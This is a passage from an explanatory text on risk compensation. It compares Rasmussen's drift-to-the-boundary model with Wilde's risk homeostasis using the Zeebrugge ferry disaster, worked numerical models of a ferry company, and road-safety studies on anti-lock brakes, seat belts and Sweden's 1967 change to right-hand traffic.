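The docking, staffing and loading decisions fit Rasmussen's model well, because each saved time or money and none alone would have capsized the ferry. The excess weight is a less convincing example. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident lists overloaded lorries and excess passengers among the causes of impaired stability, but the inquiry did not think overloading caused the capsize. Rasmussen and Svedung treat the overloading as a sign of how the company approached its limits.

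Ships of the same company had put to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions. Managers knew of some of these and did not alert the other captains. When a captain asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, one response was to ask whether the crew needed lights to tell them that the deck storekeeper was "awake and sober", and management refused. Some people on the ships had therefore seen the danger and reported it to managers on shore. Consistent with Rasmussen's account, the managers may have found it easier to dismiss because the earlier sailings had ended safely. Migration can happen without negligence, but at Zeebrugge the inquiry found both sustained commercial pressure and serious failures of management, and it blamed the directors for failing to appreciate their responsibility for the safe management of their ships.

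### Would something else have triggered the accident?

Rasmussen argued that investigators put too much weight on the event that sets off an accident. By then, many people have weakened the defences, and normal variation in one person's behaviour is enough to cause an accident. He thought that if an extra safety measure had prevented this "root cause", another would very likely have set off the accident later. The man responsible for the doors might have stayed awake that evening, but the company would still have had tight timetables, vague orders and no warning lights. The five earlier sailings with open doors make his argument plausible.

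He also noted that the root cause an investigator chooses depends on where they stop looking. An investigator who wants someone to punish can stop at the man who fell asleep, but one who wants safer ferries has reason to go on to the orders that let a captain assume all was well if he heard nothing, and to the timetable that hurried the officers away from the car deck.

Rasmussen's argument is strong against measures that remove a single trigger and weaker against a barrier that works against many. Suppose ten different mistakes can each leave the doors open once in 10,000 sailings. Preventing one of them reduces the total only from about ten to nine in 10,000. A warning light that prompts the crew to close the doors nine times out of ten, whichever mistake left them open, would reduce it to about one in 10,000. Rasmussen would have added that the same pressures could weaken the new barrier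 too. Crews might come to rely on the light and stop looking at the doors.

### Do people need a target level of risk?

Rasmussen doubted that people who compensate for safety improvements are regulating risk. He suspected that risk homeostasis might be an artefact of modelling behaviour too narrowly, in terms of accidents and errors. In his account, people stay near the boundary of safe operation because they sense how the situation responds to their control. For example, a driver on a wet bend eases off when he feels the tyres begin to slip and speeds up again when the grip returns. Over many such bends, a researcher might see a steady level of risk even though the driver was responding to grip.

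Drivers can feel a tyre slip, so they would not then have to sense very small risks, as they must in Wilde's theory. This view also fits Evans's conclusion that drivers respond more to better brakes than to devices that only soften a crash. Better brakes change how the car handles, but an airbag does not. Rasmussen also saw a close match between his view and Taylor's work on arousal.

Controllability cannot fully explain how people behave, because they must also respond to the consequences of losing control. Evans's imaginary car full of dynamite handles like any other car of the same weight, yet people would surely drive it more carefully. Rasmussen's account allows for this, since he listed the risk of failure among the things that guide people's choices, along with workload, cost and the enjoyment of exploring. He objected to the idea that people keep a single abstract quantity called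 risk at a constant level.

The theories overlap more than this disagreement suggests. The costs and benefits that set Wilde's target level of risk, such as a courier's earnings, act as gradients in Rasmussen's model. If a firm paid its couriers by the hour instead of by the delivery, both theories predict that the couriers would drive more safely. Wilde would attribute the change to a lower target level, and Rasmussen to weaker pressure toward the boundary. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to find out what people notice and respond to, for example by changing how a car feels to drive without changing how dangerous it is.

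A driver can also sense the limit better than an organisation can. The tyres slip before the car leaves the road, so the driver has a chance to slow down. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* could not tell from the bridge that the doors were open, and he accelerated as if they were closed.

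## In theory, how much of an added margin is used up?

The theories described so far give different answers, and an equation from the Science Serving Society chapter makes them easier to compare:

actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change

The feedback parameter f is the offset with its sign reversed, so −1 means no benefit is left. The equation also covers changes that add danger. Suppose a switch to smaller cars would raise deaths by 10% if people drove as before. If f is −0.5, deaths rise by 5% instead.

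| Account of behaviour | Value of f | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the measure | 0 | Nothing prompts people to change |
| Drivers weigh time saved against crashes | Between −1 and 0 | They take part of the gain as speed and part as safety |
| Zero-risk model | Between −1 and 0 | Only drivers whom unease was holding back speed up |
| Risk homeostasis | −1 in the long run | People return to an unchanged target level of risk |
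| Migration | About −1, or lower | People return to the boundary, where recovery may be harder |

The value of f for migration is an interpretation, since Rasmussen wrote only that adaptation would very likely compensate for a wider margin. The value for risk homeostasis is exact, which makes it easier to refute than to confirm because, as Evans points out, a study can never show that a measure has no effect, only that any effect is smaller than some amount. Evans also preferred the name "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation", because f describes how much of a benefit is lost without explaining why.

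### A company that weighs output against accidents

People can use up all of an added margin without trying to keep risk at any particular level. The following model illustrates this with made-up numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A ferry company decides how intensively to run its sailings. It can sail faster, load more vehicles or spend less time on checks. Call the intensity x and the boundary of acceptable performance B, so that the safety margin is B − x. Each unit of intensity earns b per sailing, an accident costs L, and the probability of an accident is e^(−k(B−x)), where k measures how steeply risk rises near the boundary. The company chooses x to maximise its average profit:

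b·x − L·e^(−k(B−x))

Let b = 1, L = 1,000 and k = 2, with money in thousands of pounds. Each unit of intensity then earns £1,000 per sailing and an accident costs £1 million. Each extra unit of margin cuts the probability of an accident by 86%, because e^(−2) is about 0.14.

The company gains from running its sailings harder as long as the extra earnings exceed the extra expected loss. If the probability of an accident is p, a small increase in intensity adds expected losses at a rate of k·L·p per unit. The company therefore stops where b = k·L·p, which gives

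p = b / (kL) = 1 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.0005

This is one accident in 2,000 sailings, and it does not depend on B. Suppose a better hull moves the boundary out by one unit. If the company kept its old intensity, the probability would fall by 86%, to about 0.00007. But the expected cost of running the ships harder has also fallen by 86%, while the earnings from doing so are the same. The company therefore raises its intensity, x, by one unit, and the probability returns to 0.0005. This offsets 100% of the safety gain, and the company earns an extra £1,000 per sailing.

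In this model, a device that cuts the probability of an accident by 20% at every intensity is equivalent to moving the boundary out by about 0.11 units, and the company uses up that margin too. Conversely, if damage to the hull moved the boundary in by one unit, the company would reduce its intensity by one unit and have no more accidents than before.

Someone who saw only the accident rate might conclude that the company was aiming for one accident in 2,000 sailings. Wilde defined the target level of risk in a similar way, as the level with the greatest expected net benefit. But he treated the target as independent of how safe cars and roads are. In the model, the preferred risk is independent of the boundary only because of the assumptions behind the formula:

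- The company knows where the boundary lies and how steeply risk rises near it.
- Each extra unit of margin cuts the probability of an accident by the same proportion.
- Each extra unit of intensity earns the same amount.
- The company bears the whole loss from an accident and cares only about its average profit.
- No rule or physical limit holds intensity below the level the company prefers.
- The number of sailings stays the same.

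Drivers may not make this kind of calculation at all. Researchers have built similar models of driving, starting with O'Neill's *A decision-theory model of danger compensation* (1977), in which a driver picks the speed that best balances time against crashes. Evans thought these models overstated the importance of saving time. People stroll to their cars after work, so he doubted that they accept a greater risk of death to save a few seconds on the drive. He also found it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. But he accepted that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can easily put a value on time, which makes the model a better fit for a ferry company than for a commuter.

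### Protection that matters only in an accident

Suppose better lifeboats and hull repairs halve the loss from an accident, from £1 million to £500,000. The formula then gives an accident probability of 0.001, twice as high as before. The expected loss per sailing stays at £500, so the offset is 100% when measured by losses. But the company now has twice as many accidents, although the engineers expected no change in the number.

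This prediction fits poorly with Evans's conclusion that drivers respond little to devices that matter only in a crash. Part of the explanation may be that, as O'Neill and Williams point out, an airbag doesn't reduce the cost of repairs. Suppose injuries account for £600,000 of the original £1 million loss and damage to the ship for £400,000, and a new measure halves only the cost of injuries. The total loss per accident falls to £700,000, and the company accepts 43% more accidents. The expected cost of injuries still falls, but by 29% rather than the 50% engineers expected. The extra accidents therefore offset only 43% of the expected reduction in injury costs, even though the company has taken its whole gain as extra output.

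### When does some of the margin survive?

Each increase in intensity usually brings less benefit than the last. A ferry company may earn a lot from its first faster sailings but little from going faster still, because the remaining passengers are not in a hurry. We can represent this by subtracting c·x²/2 from the company's profit. The marginal benefit, or the extra earnings per unit of added intensity, is then R = b − c·x, which falls as x rises.

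The company now stops where R = k·L·p. Suppose the boundary moves out by a small distance ΔB and the company responds by raising its intensity by Δx. The marginal benefit falls by c·Δx. The margin has grown by ΔB − Δx, so the marginal expected loss, which was equal to R, falls by about k·R·(ΔB − Δx). These two falls must be equal for the company to be at its new best point:

c·Δx = k·R·(ΔB − Δx)

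The share of the added margin that the company uses up is therefore

Δx / ΔB = kR / (c + kR)

With R = 1, k = 2 and c = 2, the share is 2/4, or one half. If c is zero, the company uses up the whole added margin, as in the original model. If c is very large, the company has little use for extra intensity and keeps almost all of the added margin as safety. The preferred probability of an accident, R/(kL), now falls when the boundary moves out, because R falls. So a company or a driver can weigh costs and benefits as Wilde described and still become safer when technology improves.

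The share of an added margin that is used up equals the offset when the increase is small, but the two can differ widely when it is large. The table shows what happens when the boundary moves out by a whole unit for a company that started with 50 accidents per 100,000 sailings. If behaviour did not change, the company would have 7 per 100,000.

| How the company responds | Share of added margin used up | Accidents per 100,000 sailings | Offset |
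|---|---|---|---|
| Does not notice the change | 0% | 7 | 0% |
| Gains less from each extra unit of intensity (c = 2) | 36% | 14 | 17% |
| Believes the boundary moved only half a unit | 50% | 18 | 27% |
| Judges the change correctly, as in the original model | 100% | 50 | 100% |
| Believes the boundary moved one and a half units | 150% | 136 | 299% |

A company that uses up half the margin loses only about a quarter of the benefit, because the first half-unit of margin cuts accidents from 50 to 18, while the next cuts them only from 18 to 7. Similarly, drivers in Evans and Herman's experiment used up 0.37 of an extra 0.50 seconds. If half a second of margin cut accidents by 86%, the remaining 0.13 seconds would still cut them by about 41%. The drivers would then have offset 53% of the benefit by using up 74% of the added time. The two percentages are closer together if risk rises more gradually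 near the boundary.

In the last row, the company overestimates the improvement by only half a unit, but it ends up with almost three times as many accidents as before because risk rises so steeply near the boundary.

A limit on intensity can preserve the whole margin. If the ferries already sail at the highest speed the harbour authority allows, and speed is the only thing the company can change, it can't use up any of the margin that a better hull adds. If the limit were just above the current speed, the company could use up part of the margin. But the company may also run more sailings because each one has become more profitable. If every sailing is as risky as before and the company runs 20% more of them, it will have 20% more accidents in total.

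### When other people bear the loss

In the original model, the company paid for the whole accident. Suppose it pays only a tenth, and passengers, other ships and taxpayers bear the rest. The loss that matters to the company is then £100,000, and the probability it chooses is

p = 1 / (2 × 100) = 0.005

The accident rate is now one in 200 sailings, ten times what it was before. The company runs about 1.15 units closer to the boundary and earns an extra £1,150 per sailing. Its own expected loss is still £500 per sailing, but other people now bear an expected loss of £4,500 per sailing.

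The offset is also 100% at this higher level of risk. If engineers move the boundary out by one unit, the company follows it and returns to one accident in 200 sailings. If a court or a law instead made the company pay the whole loss, the probability of an accident would fall by 90% without any change to the ships. This agrees with Wilde's view that lasting improvements come from changing what people stand to gain and lose, though here the result comes from a profit calculation, not from people keeping risk at a target level.

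### People who learn from close calls

People can also use up a margin without calculating anything. Evans illustrates a later version of the zero-risk model, published by Summala in 1988, with a driver on a bend. The driver estimates the highest speed at which the car can take the bend and stays far enough below it to feel safe. Each time the driver gets round without trouble, that speed seems safe, which encourages the driver to go a little faster. But grip varies more than the driver realises, so the probability of going too fast rises steeply as the speed creeps up.

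A simple rule, not Summala's own, shows where such learning could lead. Suppose the driver goes one small step faster after every uneventful trip round the bend and 49 steps slower after a scare, such as a skid. The driver then speeds up overall if scares happen less than once in 50 trips and slows down if they happen more often, so over time the rate settles at about one in 50. Better tyres make scares rarer for a while, but the driver then speeds up until scares are as common as before.

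Under this rule, how often scares happen depends in the long run only on the size of the steps, not on the grip of the tyres. But the rule works only if people notice the scares and take them seriously. When the ferries put to sea with their doors open and arrived safely, the managers had little reason to slow down. Without scares, the speed would creep up until something else stopped it.

The same process could affect when people react as well as how fast they go. Fuller, whom Evans also discusses, suggested that drivers tend to delay unwelcome actions such as slowing down. If nothing bad happens, the habit of waiting grows stronger, and reacting later to a hazard increases the danger of a crash.

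### How many close calls end in an accident?

A driver who follows this rule keeps the number of scares steady, but the number of accidents can still change. It depends on how often people recover from a scare:

accidents = near-losses × share that people fail to recover from

In a near-loss, people come close to losing control. The second term depends on the recovery zone. Rasmussen warned that a redesign can narrow this zone or make the loss of control more sudden.

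Suppose a fleet has 100 near-losses a year and its crews fail to recover from 2% of them. A redesign halves the number of near-losses but makes each one harder to correct.

| Situation | Near-losses a year | Share not recovered | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| After it, with the old behaviour | 50 | 3% | 1.5 |
| After it, once behaviour restores the old number of near-losses | 100 | 3% | 3 |

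The engineers expected 25% fewer accidents, but the fleet has 50% more, an offset of 300%, even though the crews have taken on no more near-losses than they had before. The benefit is lost before near-losses return to 100 a year, because about 67 are enough to bring the fleet back to two accidents.

Rasmussen named ship radar as a case of compensation but did not work through the details. In fog, a cautious captain without radar sails slowly because another ship may appear at any moment. With radar, the captain can see other ships sooner and turn away earlier, which should mean fewer near-losses at the old speed. But the captain can also use the earlier warning to sail faster. Suppose the captain misreads the screen and first notices an anchored ship when it emerges from the fog half a nautical mile ahead. The captain has three minutes to avoid a collision at 10 knots, but only 100 seconds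 at 18 knots. If captains speed up until near-losses are as common as they were without radar, they may recover from fewer of them.

Improving recovery directly can also help. In the example, if better steering cut the share of unrecovered near-losses from 2% to 1%, the fleet would have one accident a year with near-losses still at 100. Near-losses would stay at that level if people responded only to them. If people instead regulated accident risk, as in Wilde's theory, they would take more chances until near-losses reached 200 and accidents were back to two. Researchers could tell which was happening by counting near-losses and accidents separately.

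Rasmussen's warning about a sudden loss of control also depends on whether people know where the boundary lies. In the ferry company model, a more abrupt boundary means a higher value of k. If k rises from 2 to 4, each step toward the boundary adds more risk, so the company chooses an accident probability of 0.00025 per sailing, half the earlier figure. But if the company thinks the boundary is half a unit further out than it is, it has 136 accidents per 100,000 sailings when k is 2 and 185 when k is 4. A more abrupt boundary therefore reduces accidents only if the company judges its position accurately enough.

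### Simulating the drift over time

The formula for the ferry company gives the end point of adaptation but not the time needed to reach it. Real organisations may never reach an end point. In Cook and Rasmussen's account of hospitals, an organisation's position between the boundaries changes continuously, and stability means the movements are small.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulates this movement using system dynamics, a method in which a computer calculates step by step how quantities build up, drain away and affect one another. In the simulation, an organisation is under pressure to improve its performance, and the boundary of acceptable performance itself drifts. This can lead the organisation to operate at a very high risk of catastrophe, which the paper calls "flirting with the margin". The simulation reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described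 in a variety of scenarios, and experiments with it pointed to some ways of improving safety.

The result supports Rasmussen's reasoning by showing that the forces he described are enough to produce a drift toward disaster. It is much weaker evidence about real companies, because the modellers built those forces into the simulation. Estimating how much of an added margin is used up would also require knowing how strong the forces are in practice and how quickly people respond to them.

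*Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* reports seven simulation models of safety, found through a search that it describes as not comprehensive. One of them, by Rudolph and Repenning, is a general theory of how organisations cope with a steady stream of familiar interruptions. Another, by Cooke, simulates the relationships that could have led to the 1992 explosion at the Westray mine in Nova Scotia, Canada. Researchers can check a model like Cooke's against a real mine's history, but such a model, like Rasmussen's court reports, covers only a company that had a disaster.

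A drifting boundary also makes it harder to say how much of an added margin people have used up. Suppose a company treats whatever it did last year as acceptable and gives up 5% of its remaining margin every year. Engineers then widen the margin by 20%, from 100 units to 120. After four years it has shrunk to about 98, so the company appears to have used up the whole gain when compared with the period before the improvement. But without the improvement the margin would have shrunk to about 81, so it is still 20% wider than the margin of a similar company that received no improvement.

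## What happened to road accidents when cars and roads were made safer?

To work out how much of a safety measure's benefit drivers offset by taking more risks, researchers need to know how many accidents there would have been without the measure. They seldom know this, because traffic grows, recessions come and go, police start breath-testing drivers, and people who buy safer cars may drive differently from people who don't. Most of the long arguments about the road evidence are about this number. In the early 1980s, researchers in Munich avoided much of the problem by randomly choosing which taxi drivers would have better brakes.

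### Anti-lock brakes on Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car usually stops sooner and the driver can still steer. Track tests confirmed both effects, according to Evans's Science Serving Society chapter. Evans also cites an estimate by Langwieder, based on German crash records, that fitting the brakes to every car could prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. The estimate assumed that drivers would behave as before.

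Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested a prediction drawn from Wilde's theory that anti-lock brakes would prevent no accidents in the long run. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they also gathered data on how the drivers accelerated, how they behaved and what they thought of the brakes.

The cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others or, in some accounts, slightly more often. They had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much the brakes would help in certain conditions. Evans thought drivers had reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified.

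On Evans's reading, drivers offset about 100% of the brakes' benefit if all crashes count equally. But the crashes that the brakes seemed to have caused were less severe than the ones they prevented, so he concluded that the brakes had reduced harm, but by less than engineers expected.

An equal number of crashes is also weaker evidence of full compensation than it may seem. If each group had about 300 crashes, chance alone could easily make one total 15% higher than the other, enough to hide a real reduction of 10%. Taxi drivers may also compensate more than other motorists, since many earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

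### Who buys the safer car?

Random assignment matters because drivers normally choose their own cars. German insurance data showed that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been more likely to buy them. Hoy et al. (2023) therefore distinguish selection (who buys a safety technology) from offsetting behaviour (how the technology changes their driving). Both can raise the crash rate of the safer cars, but only offsetting behaviour reduces the safety margin that the technology adds.

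Studies of airbags have reached opposite conclusions because of the same difficulty. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, describe one study that found that drivers with airbags drove more aggressively and endangered other people. Another attributed the pattern to the kind of driver who chose airbags, and found no evidence that the airbags changed anyone's driving.

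Selection can also bias results in favor of safety devices. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Clifford Winston, Fred Mannering and a colleague found that safety-conscious Americans were more likely than others to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes, but that the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. This supports compensation more strongly than the German insurance data do, because careful buyers should have made the devices look more effective than they were.

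Later crash data for cars show that the mix of crashes changed, as it did in Munich. A 2004 analysis found that anti-lock brakes reduced collisions between vehicles by 18% but increased crashes in which a car ran off the road by 35%. This increase could occur without riskier driving, because a driver whose wheels no longer lock can steer during an emergency stop and may swerve off the road.

### The same brakes on motorcycles

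Motorcycles with anti-lock brakes have a better record. *Effects of antilock braking systems on motorcycle fatal crash rates* (Teoh, 2013) cites an earlier estimate that the brakes reduced the rate of fatal crashes by 37%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 58%. In 2010 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, published its own analysis, which found no statistically significant effect on crash risk, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) wrote to the agency to object. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because an estimate this uncertain can easily lose statistical significance in a different sample.

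A larger comparison has since narrowed the range. Teoh (2022), in *Motorcycle antilock braking systems and fatal crash rates*, used American data from 2003 to 2019 to study 65 models sold both with and without antilock brakes. Motorcycles with antilock brakes had 22% fewer fatal crashes per registered vehicle per year. IIHS's *Largest study of its kind strengthens argument for motorcycle ABS* (2021) breaks the result down by type.

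| Type of motorcycle | Fewer fatal crashes with anti-lock brakes |
|---|---|
| Standard and cruiser | 32% |
| Touring and sport touring | about 25% |
| Sport | 19% |
| Supersport | 12% |

HLDI, an affiliated institute that analyses insurance losses, had earlier found that owners of motorcycles with the brakes made over 20% fewer collision claims.

Teoh could not assign antilock brakes at random, so careful riders may have been more likely to pay for them. He checked the age, speeding, alcohol levels and helmet use of riders in fatal crashes and found them broadly similar with and without antilock brakes. This makes a difference in caution less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the comparison covers only riders who crashed. He also counted crashes per registered motorcycle, so the reduction per kilometre would be larger than 22% if owners of motorcycles with antilock brakes rode further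 than other owners, and smaller if they rode less.

The result may differ from that of the Munich taxis because a car skids when a wheel locks, whereas a motorcycle may fall over. Riders who fear falling sometimes brake too gently and hit something they could have avoided. Anti-lock brakes may make them more willing to brake fully, a behavioural adaptation that would add to the benefit. The smaller effect on supersport motorcycles could mean that their riders use up more of the added safety margin, but it could equally mean that better brakes help less at the speeds they ride.

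### Sweden changes sides

For Wilde's theory to hold, people must also become more careful when the roads seem more dangerous. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. The government had run a long education and advertising campaign, and it banned non-essential traffic for several hours around the 5 a.m. changeover. Many people expected more accidents, at least at first.

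There were fewer accidents. The next day, a Monday, 125 were reported, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, and nobody died. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% and returned to normal over about six weeks. Deaths also fell sharply, but took 18 months to return to their earlier level according to Wilde, or about two years according to other accounts.

In a debate with colleagues, Wilde argued that drivers had overestimated the danger and stayed unusually careful until they learned from experience that it was smaller than they thought. Evans also counted the switch as a case where people more than compensated for an added danger.

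Sweden's switch to driving on the right is good evidence that people respond to danger they perceive, but it is weak evidence about whether they return to a target level of risk. Once Swedes were used to the change, their roads were probably about as dangerous as before, so nearly any theory would predict that accidents would return to about their old level. A proper test of homeostasis requires a change that makes roads permanently safer or more dangerous.

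Sweden's switch to driving on the right may have made overtaking slightly safer for good, because more than 90% of Swedes already drove cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gives a better view for overtaking when traffic keeps to the right. If so, the return of deaths to their old level would support Wilde's theory. But nobody has established how many deaths the better view should have prevented, or how many the education campaign prevented while drivers still remembered it.

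Insurance claims and deaths may have returned to normal at different rates because drivers slowed down without avoiding many more collisions. Most claims are for minor damage, whereas a small reduction in speed can make a serious crash much less deadly. In support of this explanation, one monograph on the switch reported that fatal accidents were far below average in the first two months, while the total number of accidents was about average.

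Evans found similar responses to lasting dangers. In a collision between two small cars, a driver was 2.35 times as likely to be killed or seriously injured as in a collision between two large ones. Yet collisions between small cars caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries than collisions between large cars, relative to the number registered and after correcting for drivers' ages. Small cars must therefore have hit each other only about 30% as often as large cars did (0.70 ÷ 2.35). Their drivers may have been more careful because small cars are noisier and less stable. But people who like to drive fast may prefer larger, more powerful cars, and correcting for age would not remove that difference.

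### Peltzman's missing deaths

Peltzman's 1975 claim that the benefits of car safety regulation were completely offset relied on a forecast. He fitted an equation to American death rates per mile from 1947 to 1965, using income, alcohol consumption, vehicle speed, the proportion of young people, the cost of an accident and a steady time trend. He then used the equation to predict what death rates would have been in later years without the regulation. *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (Jackson, 1991) reviews the method and the dispute.

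If the new safety features had saved lives, actual death rates should have been lower than Peltzman's predictions. Across all road users, they were slightly higher on average, and in 1972 the prediction was 4.7% below the actual rate. Car occupants died less often than predicted, while pedestrians and other people outside cars died more often. Peltzman concluded that occupants had kept part of the added protection, but that their more intensive driving had endangered everyone else.

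Small errors in such a forecast accumulate. Suppose a researcher expects deaths per mile to fall by 3.5% a year without regulation, when they would have fallen by 3%. After seven years, the forecast will be about 3.6% too low, an error equal to most of the gap Peltzman found for 1972.

Several of Peltzman's explanatory variables had also risen together over the years. If incomes and speeds both climb steadily, an equation cannot reliably separate their effects on deaths, and its forecasts may be wrong when one of these trends changes. Joksch raised this objection in 1976 and also doubted that Peltzman's measure of accident costs had much to do with the costs drivers faced. In a 1977 reanalysis, Robertson reported numerous errors in the work and showed that the model failed to predict death rates even for years before regulation.

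Researchers who copied the method in other countries got conflicting results. Lindgren and Stuart applied it to Swedish safety laws from 1965 to 1973 and found far fewer occupant deaths than forecast, which suggested that the laws had worked. Conybeare examined Australia's seat-belt laws and found the same pattern as Peltzman, with fewer deaths than predicted inside cars and more outside them. But the variables in his equation were highly correlated with one another (0.76 to 0.95), and he acknowledged that small changes to the equation altered its coefficients erratically.

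In 1981, Robertson instead compared death rates for vehicles of different types and ages, and estimated that regulation had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. Orr objected that Robertson had included trucks, to which the regulations did not apply, and repeated the calculation for cars alone.

| Analysis | Deaths prevented among occupants | Deaths prevented among other road users |
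|---|---|---|
| Robertson | 26,500 | 10,600 |
| Orr | 700 to 5,900 | between 3,600 extra deaths and 5,400 prevented |

Jackson found it odd that padded dashboards and seat belts would save thousands of pedestrians and cyclists. The dual braking systems could have saved some of them, but a figure as high as 10,600 suggests that Robertson's estimate also included the effects of other improvements. Graham's analysis of car model years had a similar problem, because cars built from 1974 to 1981 appeared even safer than the first regulated models despite having no new safety equipment.

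These disputes leave the total effect of the American regulations uncertain, but Peltzman, Robertson and Orr all found some benefit for the people inside the cars. The disagreement is over how large that benefit was and whether the regulations led to more deaths among other road users.

### What drivers do when they belt up

Seat belts allow a more direct test, because researchers can watch people drive before and after a law requires them to wear belts. Lund and Zador did this in Newfoundland, where a law raised belt use from 16% to 77%. For comparison, they used Nova Scotia, another Canadian province, which had no such law and where belt use hardly changed. In both provinces they measured drivers' speed, their distance from the car in front, whether they stopped at amber lights, and whether they turned left across oncoming traffic.

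After Newfoundland's seat belt law, driving there changed in much the same way as in Nova Scotia, which had no such law, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways. If belts had made people reckless, driving in Newfoundland should have got worse compared with Nova Scotia. The comparison is stronger evidence than a forecast of deaths, because the researchers observed the behaviour that compensation is supposed to change and could use Nova Scotia to judge what would probably have happened without the law. They can't rule out changes they did not measure, such as drivers paying less attention.

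Experiments on individual drivers have produced mixed results. Janssen (1994) studied both habitual wearers and habitual non-wearers of seat belts and concluded that people drove faster and less carefully with a belt on. Evans describes a test-track study that found no systematic change in speed when drivers put belts on or took them off. Studies of non-wearers are particularly relevant to a seat-belt law, because non-wearers are the people it affects. Habitual wearers may already have adapted to the belt, so taking it off for an afternoon may alarm them and make them slow down.

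Belt laws can also save fewer lives than expected for reasons other than drivers taking more risks. Suppose nobody wears a belt, and wearing one halves the chance of being killed. A law persuades 80% of drivers to buckle up, so engineers expect deaths to fall by 40%. But the remaining 20% are the riskiest drivers and accounted for 40% of deaths before the law. Belts halve only the other 60%, so deaths fall by 30%. The benefit is a quarter smaller than expected, even though everyone drives as before.

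Evans calls this selective recruitment. Once he allowed for it, the fall in deaths after belt laws roughly matched what the belts should have achieved. He estimated the feedback parameter f (the offset with its sign reversed) at between −0.1 and 0.2. On that estimate, drivers used up at most 10% of the benefit and may have added up to 20% to it, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds people that they could crash. He reached a similar conclusion about American states that repealed their motorcycle-helmet laws. Deaths rose by about as much as expected from the loss of protection, so riders had not compensated by taking more care.

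Several studies of deaths after belt laws also count against full compensation, although none is decisive:

- Reinfurt and colleagues estimated that deaths among the people covered by North Carolina's law fell by about 11% once police could impose a $25 fine. Other road users showed no consistent change.
- Mackay found 25% fewer fatal and serious casualties after Britain's law of 1983. Adams replied that breath testing for alcohol had come in at the same time and could explain the fall.
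- Cohen and Einav (2003) analysed American belt laws and found that they clearly reduced deaths. They found no evidence that higher belt use significantly affected how people drove.
- Houston and Richardson (2007) found lower death rates among pedestrians and other people outside cars when more Americans wore belts, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts.

Houston and Richardson's result makes it hard to believe that seat belts shift many deaths from drivers to pedestrians. It does not show that belts protect pedestrians, because states with high belt use may also have more cautious drivers or better policing, which the researchers' adjustment for other safety policies may not capture.

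### Paying drivers not to crash

In a simulator, researchers can control conditions that they can only estimate on the road. Jackson and Roger Blackman had 13 men and 11 women each complete four ten-minute simulated drives. Each drive had either a high or a low speed limit, with a fine for breaking it, and an accident cost the driver either fifty cents or two dollars.

Wilde's theory predicts that raising the cost of accidents will reduce them, but that restricting one risky behaviour, such as speeding, will make no lasting difference because drivers will take risks in other ways. Jackson and Blackman's results, published in 1994, agreed with both predictions. They reported that people drove faster when speed limits were higher and fines were smaller, but had no more accidents. When accidents cost more, drivers had far fewer of them without slowing down, presumably because they paid more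 attention or took fewer risks of other kinds.

The first result does not favour Wilde's theory over its rivals, because a higher cost per accident also led to fewer accidents in the model of the ferry company, which had no target level of risk. The second result is more specific to Wilde's theory, but the evidence for it is weaker. An experiment with only 24 people driving for a few minutes at a time can miss a real difference in accidents between the two speed limits.

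Speeding fines also pose a problem for Wilde's theory. He counts them among the costs of risky behaviour, so raising them should lower the target level of risk. A supporter can answer that a speeding fine makes only speeding more expensive, and drivers can take other risks instead. If so, the theory needs a way to predict which penalties will change the target and which will only lead drivers to take different risks.

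Hoyes and colleagues report a more general objection to simulators that award points. Points are a poor substitute for what people gain from taking real risks, and they may also reveal to participants what the experimenter hopes to see. The same objection applies to small sums of money. Participants in a simulator also learn about crashes by having them, whereas most real drivers go for years without one. Jackson's experiment therefore shows that people can compensate fully when feedback is more frequent and immediate than it is on the road.

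### Per kilometre, per hour or per head?

Over several decades, the fall in deaths per kilometre looks like a simple refutation of risk homeostasis. Wilde objected that his theory says nothing about kilometres. Jackson gives his equation:

A = R × H × N

Here A is the total accident loss of a population, R its average target level of risk, H the average number of hours a person spends in traffic, and N the number of people. Accident loss per hour in traffic is A/(H × N), which equals R. Loss per person is A/N, which equals R × H. If R stays the same while cars become faster and roads safer, people can travel further in an hour and the loss per kilometre will fall.

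This defence works only if speed rises enough. Risk per hour is risk per kilometre multiplied by speed. Evans reports that deaths per unit of distance on one class of American rural road were more than nine times as high as on urban interstates. For the risk per hour to be equal, someone who drove at 100 km/h on the interstate would have to drive at 11 km/h on the rural road. Wilde's theory predicts lower speeds on the more dangerous roads, but drivers do not slow down nearly that much.

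The comparison over time has the same problem. American road deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, so average speed would have had to rise tenfold to keep the risk of death per hour constant. Evans accepted that converting death rates into rates for other kinds of accidents would change these ratios, but he thought it inconceivable that this would eliminate the differences.

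Deaths per head fit Wilde's theory better. By his account, they showed no clear trend in the United States from the early 1920s to 1987, while deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. The distance travelled per person must therefore have grown about ninefold. If average speed doubled over the same period, people would have spent about four and a half times as many hours on the road, and their risk of death per hour would have fallen by almost 80%. Wilde's equation would then imply that the target level of risk also fell by almost 80%, since the loss per head stayed constant while the hours increased.

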